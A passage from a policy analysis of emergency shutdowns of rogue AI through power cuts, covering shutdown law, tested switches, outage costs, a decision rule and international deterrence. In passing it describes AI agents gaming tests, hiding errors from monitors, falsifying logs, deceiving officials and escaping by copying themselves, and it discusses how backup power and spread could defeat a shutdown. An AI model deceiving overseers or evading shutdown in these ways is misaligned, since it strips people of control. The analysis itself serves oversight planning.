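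Colgan and colleagues make the same complaint about current proposals in general, which focus on who should decide to stop an AI and say too little about how to carry out the decision. Feldgoise and colleagues partly address this. They think an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require a combination of broad interventions, which need more coordination than blocking one user. A law could provide for this by letting one official direct several owners in a single order. The network provider would disconnect the site first, the building's operator would then open the breakers beyond the batteries, and the utility would disconnect the feeder last.

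### Making a tested shutdown a condition of connection

Before a data center opens, regulators could secure the means to shut it down, which would avoid some of these problems. A developer that wants a grid connection has a strong reason to accept conditions, because the wait for a connection can take years.

Grid operators already attach conditions to service to protect the supply. According to Compute Law Blog, one PJM proposal would require sites of 50 MW or more to accept curtailment in emergencies, without payment, as a condition of service. The Associated Press reported that an earlier PJM proposal, under which new data centers might not be guaranteed electricity in an emergency, upset power plant owners and technology companies. Many doubted that PJM had the legal authority to enforce it, and some warned that the uncertainty would drive away investors. The Data Center Coalition, an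 industry group, wants flexible standards because some sites cannot switch to backup power as easily or quickly as others. It also wants grid operators to pay data centers that shut down voluntarily.

A state could also require the owner of any site above, say, 50 MW to show, before the site receives full service, that staff can stop its computers by disconnecting the grid supply, generators and batteries within ten minutes of a valid order. Each year an inspector would choose a section of the site and watch the staff disconnect it. If each section lost four hours of work a year to the test, the site would lose about 0.05% of its computing time. Testing the sections on different days would avoid a large sudden loss of load.

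The state could impose such a condition without defining a rogue AI, because the condition concerns only the ability to shut down. That ability would also be useful in a fire or a flood. Using it would stop the backup power too, which a utility disconnection would not.

A state would still need a separate law giving somebody the authority to order the use of a tested switch. The condition would not cover off-grid sites unless the state attached it to their building or air-quality permits. It would probably not cover existing sites either, because governments often exempt them from new rules, as Texas has proposed for its ride-through requirements. No power threshold would cover a single server in a colocation building, though a rule that applied to the whole building would ensure that its operator could switch off any rack.

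### Objections to a switch in government hands

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, criticize lawmakers for leaving unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act answers the first two questions better than the third. Taken literally, its trigger covers any large AI that pursues a goal its operator did not intend. A coding agent that cheated on its tests to make its work look finished would qualify, and so might a chatbot that hid a mistake from a monitoring system. The trigger is also too narrow in one respect, because an incident must already have occurred. An agent plainly preparing to do something terrible would be covered only if its preparations met one of the four conditions.

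A broad trigger can cause many mistaken shutdowns even if officials are careful. Suppose they receive 500 serious reports a year, of which two call for a shutdown. If they misjudge only 1% of the other 498, they will order about five unnecessary shutdowns a year, more than twice the number of justified ones. That many mistakes would be tolerable for a narrow measure, such as suspending one account, but not for shutting down a campus that serves hospitals and banks. The bill's proportionality requirement helps, as does CSET's advice to look for the least disruptive measure that would work.

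Officials could also agree on warning signs in advance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a method that intelligence agencies call indications and warning. Analysts list the observable steps that would precede a feared event, such as an invasion, and then watch for them. For a rogue AI, the list might include unexplained copying of model files or unauthorized new accounts. A published list would make an order to cut power easier to justify to a judge, but an AI could read it too, so officials might want to keep some indicators secret.

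Abuse is a more serious worry than error, since a government could shut down a company that had criticized it or refused it a contract. The use of section 202(c) to keep an old power plant open shows how far an administration can stretch an emergency power. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the first appeal goes to the secretary who gave the order, and it fails if the secretary does not reply within five days. The company could then ask the appeals court to suspend the order, but by then it might have lost many of its customers.

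A simple remedy would be to make every order expire after, say, 72 hours unless a judge renewed it. That would give officials time to cut the connections, secure the servers and examine the evidence, while limiting the harm from a bad order. They would have to present their evidence quickly, though, which could be hard if the AI had falsified the logs. Rosenfeld would avoid the problem by giving neither government nor industry a selective switch. His weekly breakers would treat every site alike, which would keep a president from using them to punish one company but also keep anyone from using them to stop one dangerous AI.

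Paul's objection about innovation applies less to the AI Kill Switch Act than to a requirement to rewire existing data centers. The Act's thresholds exclude small companies and academic work, and a company that can already stop its own models would have little to build. Rewiring existing data centers would cost much more.

A remote switch could become a target. In December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of Ukrainian utilities, opened circuit breakers remotely and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. An attacker with access to a central switch for every large data center in Texas could do much more damage, because the sudden loss of load could be more than the state's grid can safely withstand. A rogue AI might use the switch against rival systems or the grid, or block anyone from using it against the AI.

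Utilities already operate many breakers remotely, so some of this risk exists today at the grid connection. That is not a reason to put the breakers behind the batteries on a network too. It would be safer for a government to send an order and for staff at the site to check it by a second route, such as a call to a number they already have on paper, before turning a physical switch. This would add perhaps ten minutes and require trained people on every shift, but it would also guard against a forged order, which could otherwise be as simple as a phone call in an official's cloned voice.

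Even a well-protected switch might not work. Axios reports that researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. The staff at the switch could refuse an order that looked wrong, but an AI that had deceived the officials might deceive the staff too.

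## What a power cut would cost

An official with clear authority to order a power cut would still have to decide whether it was worth the harm. Cutting power to one AI campus for a day would probably cost tens of millions of dollars. A day-long blackout of a large region would cost billions and would probably kill people. The table gives rough costs for four sizes of cut, each lasting 24 hours.

| What loses power | Rough cost of 24 hours | Who bears most of it |
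|---|---|---|
| One gigawatt AI campus | $20–30 million, plus repairs | The site's owner |
| Every large AI site in the United States | $0.4–2 billion | AI companies and their users |
| All data centers in a region such as Northern Virginia | $4–10 billion | Businesses and the public, many of them far away |
| A region's whole grid | $12 billion, or far more in extreme weather | Households and businesses in the region |

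### One AI campus

If a single campus loses power, very expensive equipment earns nothing while it ages. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a 1 GW campus costs about $41 billion, and that about two-thirds of this pays for computing equipment. If the owner writes off $40 billion evenly over five years, each idle hour wastes

$40 billion ÷ (5 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $0.9 million.

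Other estimates are close to this. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, expects a campus of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks to cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. It puts annual depreciation at six times the $1.3 billion power bill, which also works out at about $0.9 million an hour. Epoch AI's estimate, which includes financing, electricity, staff and taxes, is $8.5 billion a year for a gigawatt of computing equipment, or about $1 million an hour.

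The cost depends a lot on how long the chips stay useful. Epoch AI's figure rises to $13 billion a year (about $1.5 million an hour) if computing equipment lasts three years, and falls to $7 billion (about $0.8 million an hour) if it lasts seven. The owner of an idle site saves on electricity, but only about $67,000 an hour under Epoch AI's assumptions about prices and usage.

Lost revenue may be somewhat higher than the write-off. If the owner rented out all 420,000 chips on a gigawatt campus at an illustrative $3 an hour each, a power cut would cost it about $1.3 million an hour, or $30 million a day. Adding this to the write-off would count the same loss twice, because the owner pays for the equipment out of that revenue. Society would lose less than the owner as long as customers could move their work to another site.

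Repairs could cost more than the lost time. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, the computing equipment on a gigawatt campus costs about $67,000 per chip. If 0.5% of the chips failed to restart, replacing all 2,100 at that price would cost about $140 million, as much as six days of idle equipment. Many of these faults would need only a cheap part, so the true figure should be lower. The work lost from an interrupted training run would probably be worth less than $1 million.

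Even with expensive repairs, cutting power to one campus for a day should cost less than $200 million. That is a lot for the owner but very little compared with the cost of a serious disaster.

### Every large AI site in a country

AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If large AI sites in the United States account for 20 GW, switching them all off would cost their owners about $440 million to $600 million a day, at $0.9 million to $1.3 million an hour for each gigawatt.

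Users would lose more than that, because they could no longer switch to another provider. People generally buy a service only if it is worth at least its price to them, and it is often worth much more. If AI were worth three times what customers paid for it, a day without it would cost them about $1.8 billion. Nobody has measured this multiple well, and it probably varies widely between, for example, a student writing an essay and a company whose customer service runs on AI agents.

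The cost would also grow with the length of the cut, though not necessarily in proportion. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, AI companies increasingly rent their sites from separate firms, which borrow against the future rent. A one-day cut would hardly affect rent payments, but a cut lasting months could leave some of these firms unable to repay their lenders. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that outsiders can't easily tell who is exposed to such losses.

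### What cloud outages have cost

Cutting power to every data center in a region would affect much more than AI. The best evidence of these effects comes from accidental outages at cloud providers.

On October 20, 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, disrupted its main region, in Northern Virginia. Two automated systems had tried to update the same data at the same time, according to Actuarial Review, while the servers still had power. The worst phase lasted about two and a half hours, and patchier disruption continued for another seven and a half hours. Parametrix, a company that monitors and insures cloud services, estimated that US companies lost $500 million to $650 million, as reported in Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025).

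That is roughly $57 million an hour, or $1.4 billion for a full day. AWS has only some of the data centers in Northern Virginia. If all of them together supported three times as much business as AWS's alone, a day without them would cost about $4 billion. The cost could be higher, because many customers rely on a second provider nearby, and a regional cut would disable both. An upper figure of $10 billion seems reasonable, though no outage so far has been large enough to test it.

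Insurers' figures for such events vary widely. CyberCube, a firm that models cyber losses, put insured losses from the 2025 AWS outage at $38 million to $581 million and counted about 70,000 affected organizations, according to Risk & Insurance's *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M* (2025). Recamara's *Amazon Web Services outage losses could reach $581M* reports that CyberCube expected the total to fall near the lower end.

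Microsoft 365, a set of office programs that includes email, failed for much longer in November 2026. Severe disruption lasted about 18 hours and the whole event about 38. *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) collected estimates of the insured losses. Despite the length of the outage, CyberCube thought the losses would most likely be below $100 million, partly because people could find other ways to do their work.

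Insured losses leave out much of the harm. Policies that cover an outside provider's failure often pay only after a waiting period of eight to twelve hours, and some cover only malicious attacks. If a government ordered the cut, insurers might refuse to pay, and affected businesses would probably ask the government for compensation.

The most expensive recent failure came in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows machines, including computers that people needed for physical work. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, not counting Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. A power cut would probably do similar harm if it stopped airline and hospital systems, but comparatively little if it stopped only chatbots.

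### Why hospitals and payments would lose service too

A cloud provider divides each region into zones, each a group of data centers with its own power supply. Within a zone, ordinary servers and AI chips may share a building, and the provider decides which machine runs each customer's program. A utility that disconnects the building cannot choose which of these customers to cut off.

Cutting power to a data center may affect customers far away. A hospital's generators can keep its lights and ventilators running, but its staff may be unable to open patient records if the software runs in a data center that has lost power in another state. An emergency call center may still have working radios but lose the map that shows where its ambulances are.

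Payments are vulnerable because each one depends on several companies. A card payment may need responses from the shop's payment processor, the shop's bank, the card network and the customer's bank. If each of the four had a 5% chance of depending on the affected building with no substitute elsewhere, about 19% of payments would fail (1 − 0.95⁴). The 2025 AWS outage disrupted the payment app Venmo and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

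An accident in May 2026 shows what cutting power to one building can do. Cooling failed at an AWS data center in Northern Virginia, and the overheating led to a loss of power, according to CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’*. Coinbase halted trading, The Stack reported. AWS moved traffic to other zones and restored power several hours later. Customers who had spread their work across zones probably coped much better than those who hadn't.

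In March 2026, military strikes damaged one AWS region in the United Arab Emirates and took another in Bahrain offline. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) reports that AWS encouraged customers in the Middle East to back up their data or move to other regions. Moving would have worked because the other regions still had power. It would not help in a nationwide power cut, and it would be dangerous if a rogue AI could move along with the customers' programs.

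Even small, ordinary data centers are expensive to switch off. Esparza and colleagues cite a several-year-old estimate that unplanned downtime costs an average of $8,851 a minute, or about $530,000 an hour. That is more than half the hourly cost of idle equipment on a gigawatt campus, although the average data center is a tiny fraction of that size. Esparza and colleagues add that people in a disaster need communications to find supplies and to know whether to evacuate. An AI emergency might be such a disaster, and a broad power cut would interfere with the response.

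### A blackout across a region

Nobody is likely to black out a region on purpose to stop an AI, but a badly planned cut could do it by accident. Economists measure the harm with the value of lost load, which is the average cost to customers of each megawatt-hour (MWh) they wanted but did not receive. If 50 GW of demand goes without power for 24 hours and the value of lost load is $10,000 per MWh, the cost is

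50,000 MW × 24 hours × $10,000 = $12 billion.

Fifty gigawatts is slightly less than the average demand in Texas. Customers there used more than 488 million MWh in 2025 (ERCOT, 2026), an average of about 56 GW.

The $10,000 figure comes from MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States. MISO (2024) recommended raising its value of lost load from $3,500 to that level, and federal regulators agreed (Cook, 2025, *FERC Approves Increase in MISO Value of Lost Load to $10K*). MISO uses the figure to set prices during shortages, so that plant owners have a reason to keep their plants ready. The figure does not directly measure what customers lose.

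Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) asked Texas households what they would pay to avoid an outage and asked businesses to estimate what one would cost them.

| Length of outage | Households, per MWh | Small businesses, per MWh | All customers, per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $3,964 | $666,907 | $35,685 |
| 8 hours | $1,407 | $195,591 | $10,435 |
| 16 hours | $1,091 | $239,280 | $13,581 |

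The cost per MWh is highest for short outages because much of the harm happens as soon as the power fails. A factory may have to throw away whatever was on its production line whether the power is off for ten minutes or three hours. The Texas utility commission adopted the one-hour figure for planning, as Utility Dive reported. Applying that figure to a full day would give $43 billion, which greatly overstates the cost. The 16-hour figure gives about $16 billion, close to the estimate above.

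The small-business figures look suspiciously high, and Brattle notes that they are at the top of the range found elsewhere. The household figures look low. A home that draws 1.5 kW would use 24 kWh in 16 hours, so the survey implies that its occupants would pay only about $26 to avoid an outage that long. That may be right for a mild weekday, but it is far too low for someone who depends on an oxygen machine or a family in a freezing house.

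### Texas in February 2021

Texas had that kind of blackout in February 2021, when a severe winter storm disabled power plants and fuel supplies. Operators cut up to 20 GW of demand at a time to save the rest of the grid, and some people had no power for days. The total energy not delivered was probably similar to the 1.2 million MWh in the $12 billion example.

The state health department counted 246 deaths. It used death certificates, reports from medical staff and cases that it had heard about informally and then verified. Insurance Journal's *Texas Officials Revise Death Count of 2021 Winter Storm to 246* (2022) gives the main causes:

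- Cold exposure killed 161 people.
- Another 25 died because an existing illness got worse, for example after they lost access to dialysis or oxygen.
- Dangerous roads killed 22.
- Carbon monoxide poisoning killed 19.
- Fires caused 10 of the deaths.

Officials classed 148 of the 246 deaths as direct, 92 as indirect and six as possible, according to The Texas Tribune (2022).

A count like this misses people whose death certificates do not mention the storm. BuzzFeed News instead compared all deaths in Texas that week with the number that would normally occur. According to KUT (2021), it estimated 702 extra deaths, with a range of 426 to 978. Ariel Karlinsky, a statistician who had advised BuzzFeed News, later raised the estimate to 814 but called it very preliminary, according to KUT (2022). This method cannot separate deaths caused by the blackout from deaths the cold would have caused anyway.

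Estimates of the damage also vary widely. Early figures cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas ran from $80 billion to $130 billion, while the San Antonio Current gives $195 billion. All are many times higher than estimates based on the value of lost load. Part of the difference is storm damage that would have happened even with the power on. But the blackout worsened some of that damage, because pipes froze and burst in unheated homes.

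The value of lost load leaves out deaths, but a dollar figure for them could be added. US transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess safety measures. At that rate, 246 deaths would add about $3 billion and 702 would add about $9 billion.

A blackout is a bad way to stop an AI because it hurts people long before it affects the computers. Heating, traffic lights and home medical equipment stop at once, while most data centers keep running on backup power, which a rogue AI might make last for weeks. By then the blackout could have killed hundreds of people, and the engineers searching for the AI could be without working phones or computers.

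The cost of any large power cut should include the risk that the cut takes down the grid. If disconnecting every data center in Northern Virginia at once had a 10% chance of causing a $12 billion blackout, that would add $1.2 billion to the expected cost. Cutting the load in stages would reduce the risk but would also give the AI more time.

### When a cut would be worth it

A simple rule compares the expected benefit of a power cut with its cost. It is worth cutting the power if

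*p* × *e* × *D* > *C*.

- *p* is the chance that the emergency is real.
- *e* is the chance that the cut works.
- *D* is the harm that a successful cut would avoid.
- *C* is the cost of the cut.

Suppose *C* is $10 billion, the upper estimate for a region's data centers, *e* is 0.2 and *D* is $1 trillion. Then *p* has to be more than 10 ÷ (0.2 × 1,000), or 5%.

The 5% threshold is so low that an official who always acted at exactly that probability would be responding to a false alarm 19 times out of 20. Twenty cuts would cost $200 billion, and the one made in a real emergency would have a one-in-five chance of preventing $1 trillion of harm, so the costs and benefits would be equal on average. Few officials would keep their jobs after three or four false alarms, so in practice they would probably wait for much stronger evidence than the rule requires.

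Backup power and copies of the AI at other sites both reduce *e*. If there is a 50% chance that staff disconnect the backup along with the grid supply, and a 40% chance that no copy resumes elsewhere, then *e* = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The table shows results under different assumptions, with *D* kept at $1 trillion.

| Situation | *C* | *e* | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff probably cut the backup too, and copies are possible | $10 billion | 0.2 | 5% |
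| Only a 10% chance that the backup stops | $10 billion | 0.04 | 25% |
| Only a 10% chance that no copy resumes | $10 billion | 0.05 | 20% |
| Both of these problems | $10 billion | 0.01 | 100% |
| One campus, with the original chances | $0.2 billion | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| A blackout in extreme weather, with backup running | $100 billion | 0.04 | 250% |

A threshold of 100% or more means the cut is not worth making even if the emergency is certain. For a single campus, by contrast, the cost is low enough that an official could reasonably act on a fairly weak suspicion, provided the site does not support hospitals or other essential services.

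False alarms affect *p*. In the earlier example of 500 serious reports a year, two of them real emergencies, suppose that officials' checks confirm 90% of the real ones. If the checks also wrongly confirm 1% of the others, a confirmed report has about a 27% chance of being real, well above the 5% threshold. If they wrongly confirm 10%, the chance falls to about 3.5%, and a $10 billion cut is no longer justified. Better detection could therefore strengthen the case for a power cut as much as better switches could. Frequent false alarms would also make staff slower to obey the next order, which would reduce *e*.

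The rule has to compare a power cut with the next best option as well as with doing nothing, which is why Colgan and colleagues put disconnection from the grid last. Suppose isolating the AI from the internet would cost $0.1 billion and have a 15% chance of working, while a regional power cut would have a 20% chance. The power cut then adds only five percentage points to the chance of success for an extra $9.9 billion, so *p* has to exceed about 20% to justify it.

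Whether to wait for more evidence before cutting the power depends on how far *e* would fall in the meantime. If *p* is 10%, cutting the power immediately has an expected net benefit of 0.1 × 0.2 × $1,000 billion − $10 billion, or $10 billion. If investigators could instead find out for certain within six hours, officials would cut the power only if the emergency was real. But if *e* fell to 0.1 during those hours because the AI was spreading, the expected net benefit of waiting would be 0.1 × (0.1 × $1,000 billion − $10 billion), or $9 billion, slightly less than that of acting at once. If *e* fell only to 0.15, waiting would be better, with an expected net benefit of $14 billion. It would therefore help to stop the AI from spreading first, by disconnecting its networks, and then investigate.

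The rule becomes hard to use when *D* is enormous. At $13 million per life, the extinction of about eight billion people would be a loss of roughly $100,000 trillion, even without counting future generations. A power cut costing $10 billion with *e* = 0.2 would then be worthwhile if the chance of a real emergency were above one in two million. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, and almost any rumor about a powerful AI might seem to raise the chance above that threshold.

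*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. It relies on the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should not postpone measures against serious and irreversible harm just because the science is incomplete. This is a good argument for preparing tested switches and better monitoring in advance. It gives less guidance during an emergency, because a broad power cut can also do serious and irreversible harm, as the deaths in Texas show. Officials would do better to decide beforehand what evidence they need for each size of cut.

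### Why the cost rises every year

The amount of equipment that a power cut would idle is growing quickly. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that the capital investments of five technology companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025, and should pass $800 billion in 2026. He expects the United States to complete 183 GW of AI data centers by 2032. At $0.9 million an hour for each gigawatt, idling all of them would cost about $4 billion a day.

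Reliance on AI probably affects the cost of a power cut more than the equipment does. A company that uses AI to draft emails can manage without it for a week, but one that has replaced its customer service staff with AI agents can't quickly rehire them, and some of their skills will have faded. If *C* grew by 30% a year while *e* and *D* stayed the same, the threshold in the first example would rise from 5% to about 19% in five years. *D* would probably grow too, since more capable AI systems could do more damage, so the threshold might not rise that fast. But officials can see the cost of a cut immediately, while they can only guess at the harm it would prevent.

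Preparation can lower the cost of a power cut. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and advises organizations to plan for one. A hospital could keep a recent copy of its patient records on its own computers, and a bank could practice processing payments without AI. Cloud providers could keep essential services out of buildings full of AI chips. If such measures halved *C*, they would also halve the threshold. They would also help in the next accidental outage.

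## When the AI runs in many places or in another country

Even if a government decides that a power cut is worth the harm, it can normally order one only within its own borders. If a rogue AI runs at a data center abroad, officials have to persuade the government there to act, or use force. If it runs in many countries, all of those governments have to act before it moves. If copies run in ten countries and each government has an independent 80% chance of cutting the power in time, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

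### What one country could do alone

Michael Vermeer's team at RAND had earlier concluded that an AI would find it very difficult to cause human extinction. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do at short notice, without other countries' help, if an AI came close anyway. It assumes that the AI has spread around the world or soon will, that it threatens humanity or the survival of the US government, and that it can keep running without human maintainers. If the last assumption is true, the dependence claim is already false, and wrecking the grid might hurt people more than the AI.

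Vermeer left out cutting power to data centers because its effect is local. He also left out strikes on power and computing infrastructure, which he thought would be hard to extend to the whole world. But he suggested that if people know which sites the AI is using, cutting power to a group of data centers or to a region would probably be better than the most drastic option he examined.

One option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), in which a nuclear explosion high above the ground creates sudden high voltages in wires and can damage the equipment connected to them. One detonation could affect more than a million square kilometers, but most of that area would receive only a weak pulse. Vermeer estimates that the pulse would exceed 75% of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometers. The contiguous United States covers about 8 million square kilometers, so reaching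 all of it at that strength would take roughly 80 detonations (Vermeer gives a range of 50 to 100). Reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

Even then, the computers might survive. A building with metal siding and no windows weakens the pulse about tenfold, and Vermeer thinks the construction of large computing sites may protect them especially well. He sees no practical way to test this without setting off a real pulse. The grid is probably more vulnerable, so a pulse might cut off the AI's electricity without harming its chips. However, data centers have backup power, unlike most homes. If the pulse destroyed many large transformers, repairs could take years, and the people fighting the AI would have to work without a grid.

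Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that HEMP may not be viable.

He is not much more hopeful about shutting down the global internet. That would contain the AI without destroying it, and the internet has so many alternative connections in so many countries that one government probably could not shut it down. He thinks specialized AI tools that hunt down the rogue AI, or compete with it for computing power, are more likely to work. But nobody has built such tools, and they might get out of control too.

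These results depend heavily on the requirement that one country act alone and immediately. Vermeer acknowledges that governments with a joint plan already in place would have other options, including coordinated local and national responses. Ordinary power cuts would fit well into such a plan.

### Shutting down the grid itself

Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, list shutting down parts of the grid as one last resort against an AI that has spread to personal computers and other machines outside data centers. The others include electromagnetic pulses and cyber weapons. They offer these as topics for research, and say it is unclear whether anyone could shut down such an AI at all.

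They also suggest measures to stop an AI from spreading that far. Cloud providers, online financial services and freelance work platforms could check more carefully that their customers are human, which would make it harder for an AI to rent servers or hire people. Governments could run publicity campaigns asking people not to cooperate with rogue AIs. These measures would cost far less than a blackout but must be in place before the AI spreads.

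Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI needs to operate worldwide: power, data centers, networks, robots and factories. He ranks them roughly by how much damage a shutdown would do, with a power shutdown doing the most.

His mildest response affects at most a single data center. A more serious incident would justify shutting down groups of data centers, disrupting networks and disabling robots. He would reserve a widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure, such as power, for when humanity was about to lose control of its future. He expects that this shutdown would affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. It would need approval at the highest political level and extremely strong evidence, which he admits may not be available quickly.

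He expects an AI to be running usually in either one data center or a very large number of them, because an AI that has left its first site has probably spread widely. If he is right, officials could go within hours from needing a power cut that does fairly little harm to needing one that does extreme harm.

A blackout also has to end, and Gruetzemacher warns that the threat may return at nearly full strength when people lift the restrictions, unless they have removed the AI first. If dormant copies were on 10,000 devices and people found 99.9% of them, about ten would remain. The only sure remedy he sees is to keep some restrictions indefinitely. For example, people could restore the power but leave networks disconnected, or replace the computers and network equipment. He doubts anyone would accept this unless the incident had already done enormous damage.

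At best, a deliberate blackout would give people time to respond, which they could use well only if they had already worked out how to clean or replace the machines.

Gruetzemacher recommends preparing for the harm by stockpiling food and medicine and installing physical controls that let people shut down energy infrastructure quickly. Officials might then be more willing to act, and an AI considering a takeover would be less sure of success. He leaves international politics out of his framework, but notes that containing an AI across borders would require either cooperation or violating other countries' sovereignty.

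### When nobody knows who is responsible

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which RAND tested how people might handle such a crisis. A total of 50 people played the US president's senior national security advisers. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

The players first learned of a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted vehicles, robots, water and power systems. They did not know who had launched it, and the response they wanted depended on whom they suspected.

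| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and try to preempt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful partner |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it from spreading | Essential partner |

The players saw these responses as incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilize against China near Taiwan while asking it to help contain an AI. In the second half of the exercise, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun to take over factories. All four groups then said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They wanted the American and Chinese governments to set up a private channel for such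 emergencies in advance.

Players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure, isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Cutting power to a compromised data center at home would also qualify, because it stops the machines whether a foreign government, terrorists or an AI controls them. Whether to cut power to a data center abroad would depend on who was responsible, because blaming the wrong culprit could start a war.

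All four groups doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown of vulnerable machines and infrastructure. They did not know what to unplug first, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical infrastructure sectors. Some wanted off switches physically built into machines, in case an attacker controlled the software. Their ideas for fighting back against the AI ranged from isolating one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

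The exercises are better evidence of what decision-makers would ask for than of what would work. They may also have been too easy, because the organizers revealed the culprit after a week. Real investigators might take longer to identify it, especially if the AI made its attack look like a foreign government's.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Governments might instead try to stop a dangerous AI before anyone finishes building it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states will do this by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. Their argument is roughly this:

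1. A state that tries to build AI far more capable than people might lose control of it, which would endanger every other state.
2. If it kept control, it could use the AI to dominate its rivals.
3. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to disable the project in either case.
4. They would probably be able to, because data centers are hard to protect.
5. A state that expects this will hold back.

"Superintelligence Strategy" calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. A state could try to protect its AI by building the data center deep underground, but the paper estimates that this would take three to five times as long as usual and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The site would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

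The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues includes a ladder of escalation that runs from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks and finally broader hostilities. The ladder lists power plants that supply data centers as possible targets of both open cyberattacks and physical attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, but they advise states to build large AI data centers far from cities so that an attack would not endanger residents.

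Distance would not fully protect the public if the data center shared a grid with those cities, because suddenly losing a large load or power plant can affect customers hundreds of miles away. A remote campus with its own power plant and no grid connection would put fewer people at risk. Off-grid sites, which are the hardest for a utility to switch off, might therefore be the safest to have nearby in a conflict.

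Losing power would disrupt a training run more than it would hinder a rogue AI that had already escaped. Training a frontier model requires a large site that rivals can probably find, and an unfinished model is unlikely to have copied itself elsewhere. But the developer could usually resume from a saved checkpoint when the power came back, so sabotaging the power supply would mostly delay training.

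Several critics doubt that states could see enough of one another's work to make the threat of sabotage credible. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal acknowledges. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that mutual threats would be stable only if each side could observe and sabotage the other well enough.

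Poor visibility could also lead to attacks on the wrong sites. Suppose a rival has 20 large AI data centers, one of which is building something dangerous. If spies have a 90% chance of flagging that one and a 10% chance of flagging each of the others, they will flag 2.8 sites on average. Only about a third of those would be dangerous, and the rest might be running ordinary services for the public.

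Hendrycks and colleagues accept that states need better information, and think the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems could eventually do some of the inspecting and report only whether a site was following the rules, so that human inspectors would not learn the site's secrets.

Escalation is a more serious problem. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the threats would slow AI development peacefully only if the important decision-makers already believed in MAIM, and there is always a risk that one of them does not. It adds that an unrestrained race would also make escalation more likely. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that states have not made their red lines clear. It is uncertain how a state would respond to an attack on its AI infrastructure, or whether AI companies and scientists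 would be legal targets in a war.

Wildeford is skeptical of the whole approach in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) later defended it in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway and that the right precautions could turn this impulse into stable deterrence.

MAIM could also make a loss of control harder to handle. A government whose AI had escaped would need other countries' help to find and shut down the copies. But if it expected rivals to attack its data centers as soon as they learned of the escape, it might keep the escape secret for days. MAIM's threats would not stop the escaped AI, because they work by influencing governments.

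In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States rely on resilience instead. The country would prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons and make its AI industry better able to withstand disruption, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down. This should reduce the temptation to strike first. But if resilience included more backup power at data centers, they would also be harder to shut down in an emergency.

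### A shutdown that countries agree on

Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches as one way to make MAIM more stable, but they do not explain how these would work. The most relevant detailed plan is a draft treaty from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fortieth of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3 405B, and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

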